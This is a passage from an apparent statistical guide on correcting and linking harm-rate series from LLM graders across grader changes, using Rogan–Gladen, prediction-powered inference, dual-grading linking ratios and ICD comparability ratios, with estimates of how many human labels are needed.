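| Uncorrected labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
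| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled a gap that was already in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Only the last method, which the next part explains, gave the right direction, and its interval still did not contain the true value.

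Fiedler recommends measuring J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, separately for each system before sharing error rates between them. In biology, the two systems' J values clearly differed. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe, however. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

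The same problem arises when the monitored chatbot gets an update, so a corrected series needs labelled examples from both versions.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator requires separate estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Prediction-powered inference needs only the grader's net error. The operator has people label a random sample of the month's items and calculates

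estimated true rate = flagged rate on all items + average of (human label − grader label) on the sample

with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose people label 15,000 of the 100,000 conversations in the running example and find 30 cases. Before the grader changes, it flags 24 of those cases and about 15 harmless conversations, or 39 in all. The average difference is (30 − 39)/15,000, or −0.06 percentage points, which corrects the flagged rate from 0.26 to 0.20 percent. After the change, the grader flags about 69 conversations in a sample like this. The difference becomes −0.26 points and corrects 0.46 to 0.20 percent.

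False positives and missed cases offset each other in this calculation. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader produced 8 false positives and missed 16 cases, which changed the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. The net error is enough to correct a count, but it is a poor guide to how reliable any one label is.

A tuned version called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when it is a poor guide to the human labels:

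estimated true rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate on all items − flagged rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, while setting λ = 0 ignores the grader and uses only the human labels. The best λ for the running example is about 0.54.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and that no standard method improves on the tuned version for yes-or-no labels. In their simulations, the tuned version's intervals were typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than the ordinary version's. When the grader was right only 60 percent of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

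They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. Two OpenAI models judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer, in three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons. The methods could use the human votes for only a tenth of each set. The average 90 percent intervals over 1,000 random divisions of the data, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
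| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the possible range, so they were almost useless. The graders' labels added nothing to the tuned intervals either, because the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample would alone have given an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, for the same website, a corrected estimate had a larger variance than one based on the human labels alone, whichever of their seven graders they used. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile.

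Chen and colleagues did not simulate true rates below 10 percent, but their formulas also apply to rarer harms. The table applies these formulas to the running example before the grader changes, with 100,000 graded conversations and human labels on a random 15,000 of them.

| Method | 95 percent margin around 0.2% |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ± 0.071 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 0.083 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | ± 0.068 |
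| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 0.054 |

With a random sample like this, Rogan–Gladen does slightly worse than ignoring the grader and counting the 30 cases that people found. A random sample contains too few cases to estimate sensitivity well, so Rogan–Gladen does better when the operator can add known cases from elsewhere, as in the earlier calculation with 200.

Rogan–Gladen is more accurate than ordinary prediction-powered inference when the true rate changes and the grader does not. Suppose the true rate doubles to 0.4 percent, so the flagged rate rises to 0.42 percent, but the operator has only the earlier labels. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.40 percent, whereas ordinary prediction-powered inference subtracts the old correction of 0.06 percentage points and gives 0.36 percent. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it was the only method they compared that remained unbiased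 when the true rate differed between the labelled and unlabelled data. If the grader changes, neither method is reliable with the old labels unless the operator runs the new grader on the labelled items.

For a long series, tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice if people can label a random sample every month. If they can label only occasionally, the operator should use Rogan–Gladen and check often that the error rates have not changed.

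### Regrading the archive

If the operator has kept the old items, the simplest way to join two series is to have the new grader relabel them all. One grader then covers every month, so the operator doesn't need error rates or a conversion factor. This removes the jump caused by changing graders, though the counts may still be too high or too low.

As the OECD example showed, the archive has to include the items the old grader rejected. The operator has to use the same prompt and settings throughout. It should also publish the old series next to the revised one so that readers can see how much the revision changed.

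A random sample from each month is often enough, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip this step. When flags are rare, the operator can regrade every item the old grader flagged that month and a random fifth of the rest, then count each new flag in that fifth five times.

Privacy rules and deleted posts are harder to work around. Pinterest keeps each day's sampled items, labels and written reasons, along with the model, prompt and policy versions, but only for a limited time. After an alert, its staff rerun the grader on the same items. They also send the posts that most affected the estimate to policy experts before accepting the change as real.

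Regrading does not remove a false trend caused by a changing mix of material. A newer model's training data may also include accounts of famous incidents, which could make the model more likely to recognise old cases than new ones.

### Linking two graders

An operator who cannot regrade the archive can have both graders label the same recent items. In a hypothetical example, they label 2,000 items that passed an initial filter.

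| | New grader flags | New grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Old grader does not flag | 40 | 1,860 | 1,900 |
| Total | 130 | 1,870 | 2,000 |

The linking ratio is the new total divided by the old one, here 130/100, or 1.3. Its uncertainty comes from the 50 items on which the graders disagree. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√((10 + 40) / (100 × 130)) = 0.062

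and the 95 percent interval for the ratio is about 1.15 to 1.47. If each grader had labelled a different set of 2,000 items, the interval would have been about 1.0 to 1.7.

Suppose the old grader flagged 500 items in June and the new one flagged 700 in July, an apparent rise of 40 percent. Multiplying June's count by the ratio of 1.3 gives 650 on the new grader's scale, which reduces the rise to 8 percent. Because the ratio is uncertain, June's count on that scale could be anywhere from about 575 to 735, so the data do not show whether there was a rise.

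The operator should choose the shared items without regard to the old grader's labels. A sample of only old flags would include the 10 items that only the old grader flags but none of the 40 that only the new one flags, and the ratio would be 0.9. A random sample of unfiltered conversations avoids this problem but has to be large. If the old grader flags 0.26 percent of conversations, finding 100 of its flags takes about 38,000 conversations. A sample of this size is usually practical because linking requires no human labels.

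The ratio between two graders' flag rates in one month may not apply to another. In the running example, the new grader flags 0.46 percent where the old one flagged 0.26 percent, a ratio of 1.77. If the true rate had been 0.4 percent in an earlier year, the new grader would have flagged 0.62 percent and the old one 0.42 percent, a ratio of 1.47. Multiplying the old grader's rate for that year by 1.77 would give a converted rate 20 percent too high.

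These two graders differ only in their false-positive rates, so the gap between them is close to 0.2 percentage points in both years. Adding 0.2 points to the old series would therefore work better than multiplying it by a ratio. A ratio works better when the graders differ mainly in sensitivity and false positives are few. The operator can tell which applies by having people check some items the graders disagree on, or by measuring the link in two periods with different flagged rates.

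Converting individual scores is harder than converting totals. Zhang and Yang tried to predict the new graders' scores for research proposals from the old graders' scores. The conversion modestly improved predictions for Qwen but worsened them for Gemma, because the relationship between old and new scores differed between the small set used to fit the conversion and the larger pool. The conversion was meaningless for Mistral, whose new version gave nearly every proposal the same score.

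### Comparability ratios for causes of death

Health statisticians have joined series in this way for decades. Countries classify deaths under the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and a new revision often disrupts mortality series, according to CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation*. The United States adopted the tenth revision for deaths from 1999 on. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) measured the effect of the change by comparing the codes that 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 received under both revisions. For each cause, it divided the number of deaths under the tenth revision by the number under the ninth to get a comparability ratio.

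| Cause of death | Ratio | A change that affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Septicemia | 1.19 | Septic shock now counts as septicemia |
| Kidney disease | 1.23 | End-stage renal disease moved into this group |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | The rules more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness |
| Cancer | 1.01 | Deaths gained from pneumonia roughly offset deaths lost to HIV and other categories |

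Without an adjustment, deaths from influenza and pneumonia would have seemed to fall by about 30 percent between 1998 and 1999. The cancer ratio is close to 1, so the total barely changed, but this can hide many individual deaths that may have moved in and out of the category. Likewise, an AI monitor with a linking ratio of 1.0 could be counting rather different incidents after a switch of graders.

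To compare the two years, the CDC multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* applies this correction to septicemia deaths. The state's adjusted 1998 figure was 379 deaths, which implies about 317 before adjustment, and it recorded 376 in 1999. The unadjusted count therefore rose by nearly a fifth, almost entirely because of the new rules. The department's range for the adjusted figure, 375.3 to 382.7, covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. Chance alone would typically move a yearly total of this size by about 19 deaths.

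The CDC warns that the national ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, because the mix of causes differs between groups. Likewise, a linking ratio for graders based on all conversations could be badly wrong for role-play or for one language, so each series an operator publishes needs its own ratio.

Missing records can also distort a ratio. The coding software rejected about a fifth of the 1996 deaths, and staff had hand-coded only 13,703 of the rejected records by the time the study came out. Anderson and colleagues therefore withheld ratios for causes that the software often rejected, such as maternal deaths. A language model may similarly refuse to grade the most graphic transcripts. If the operator drops these from the comparison, the ratio applies only to the milder ones.

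### Why a step term cannot replace dual grading

An operator with only the published totals might try to remove a change of grader by regression. The usual model is

log(count) = a + b × month + c × step

where "step" is 0 before the switch and 1 from the switch onwards. The coefficient b describes the underlying trend, and exp(c) estimates how much the switch multiplied the count.

A regression can't separate the effect of a grader change from the effect of something else that changed in the same month. Suppose a monitor counts about 100 incidents a month through June. In July the operator changes the grader, a company launches a new chatbot, and the count rises to 180. The step variables for the grader and the chatbot are both 0 through June and 1 from July on, so the regression can estimate only their combined effect.

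| Effect of the new grader | Effect of the new chatbot | July count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | None | 180 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.38-fold | 180 |
| None | 1.8-fold | 180 |

More months of data would not help, because all three explanations predict the same counts in every later month. If the operator's regression includes only the grader's step, it attributes the whole rise to the grader and removes any real increase from the series.

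Such coincidences are likely when the same company supplies both models. If a monitor uses an alias for a company's latest model as its grader and also tracks incidents involving that company's chatbot, one release can change the grader and the chatbot at the same time.

Dual grading separates the two effects because both graders score the same items, so the difference between their counts does not come from a change over time. With a linking ratio of 1.3, the new grader accounts for a factor of 1.3 and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of 1.38. The interval for the ratio, 1.15 to 1.47, implies an interval of about 1.2 to 1.6 for the remaining factor, before allowing for chance variation in the monthly counts. The remaining factor includes changes in use and reporting as well as in the chatbot's behaviour.

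### What the human labels cost

The number of labels needed to estimate a rate r to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, is about

1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.05 percentage points requires labeling about 15,000 non-cases. At one minute per label, reading each one once takes 250 hours.

| Aim | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 0.1%, within 0.05 points | About 15,000 non-cases |
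| False-positive rate of 0.1%, within 0.02 points | About 96,000 non-cases |
| Sensitivity of 80%, within 10 points | About 60 cases |
| Sensitivity of 80%, within 5 points | About 250 cases |
| Checking every flag in 100,000 conversations | 260 before the grader changes, 459 after |

Checking every flag by hand takes the least work. In the running example, reviewers would confirm 160 of the 260 flags before the change and 160 of the 459 after it, so the false rise would disappear without anyone having to estimate a false-positive rate. If there are too many flags to check, reviewers could check a random 500 and estimate the share of correct flags to within about 4 percentage points.

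Reviewers should not see the grader's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, which can pull people's labels towards the grader's. Mixing in unflagged items also helps, because reviewers who know that every item was flagged can guess the verdict. Reviewers also need a rule for borderline items. Experts at Pinterest typically find that false positives are borderline rather than plainly harmless, so reviewers who apply the policy slightly more broadly could count some of them as violations and restore part of the false rise.

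Checking flagged conversations by hand doesn't show how many cases the grader missed. The reviewers confirm 160 cases, but the other 40 remain among 99,740 unflagged conversations. If a new grader found 95 percent of cases instead of 80, the confirmed count would rise from 160 to 190 with no change in harm. Only about one in 2,500 unflagged conversations is a missed case, so reviewers would have to read roughly 7,500 unflagged conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

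A second model can reduce this work by scoring conversations for risk, so that people read more of the suspicious ones. A conversation sampled at ten times the normal rate gets a tenth of the normal weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased. At Pinterest, sampling by risk score as well as by number of views gave 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size.

An operator can weight the sample too heavily toward items with high risk scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46 percent. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because the sample then contained very few low-scoring items and each violation among them carried a very large weight. Missed cases are often those that a risk model also scores as safe, so a search for them must still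 include some conversations that look harmless.
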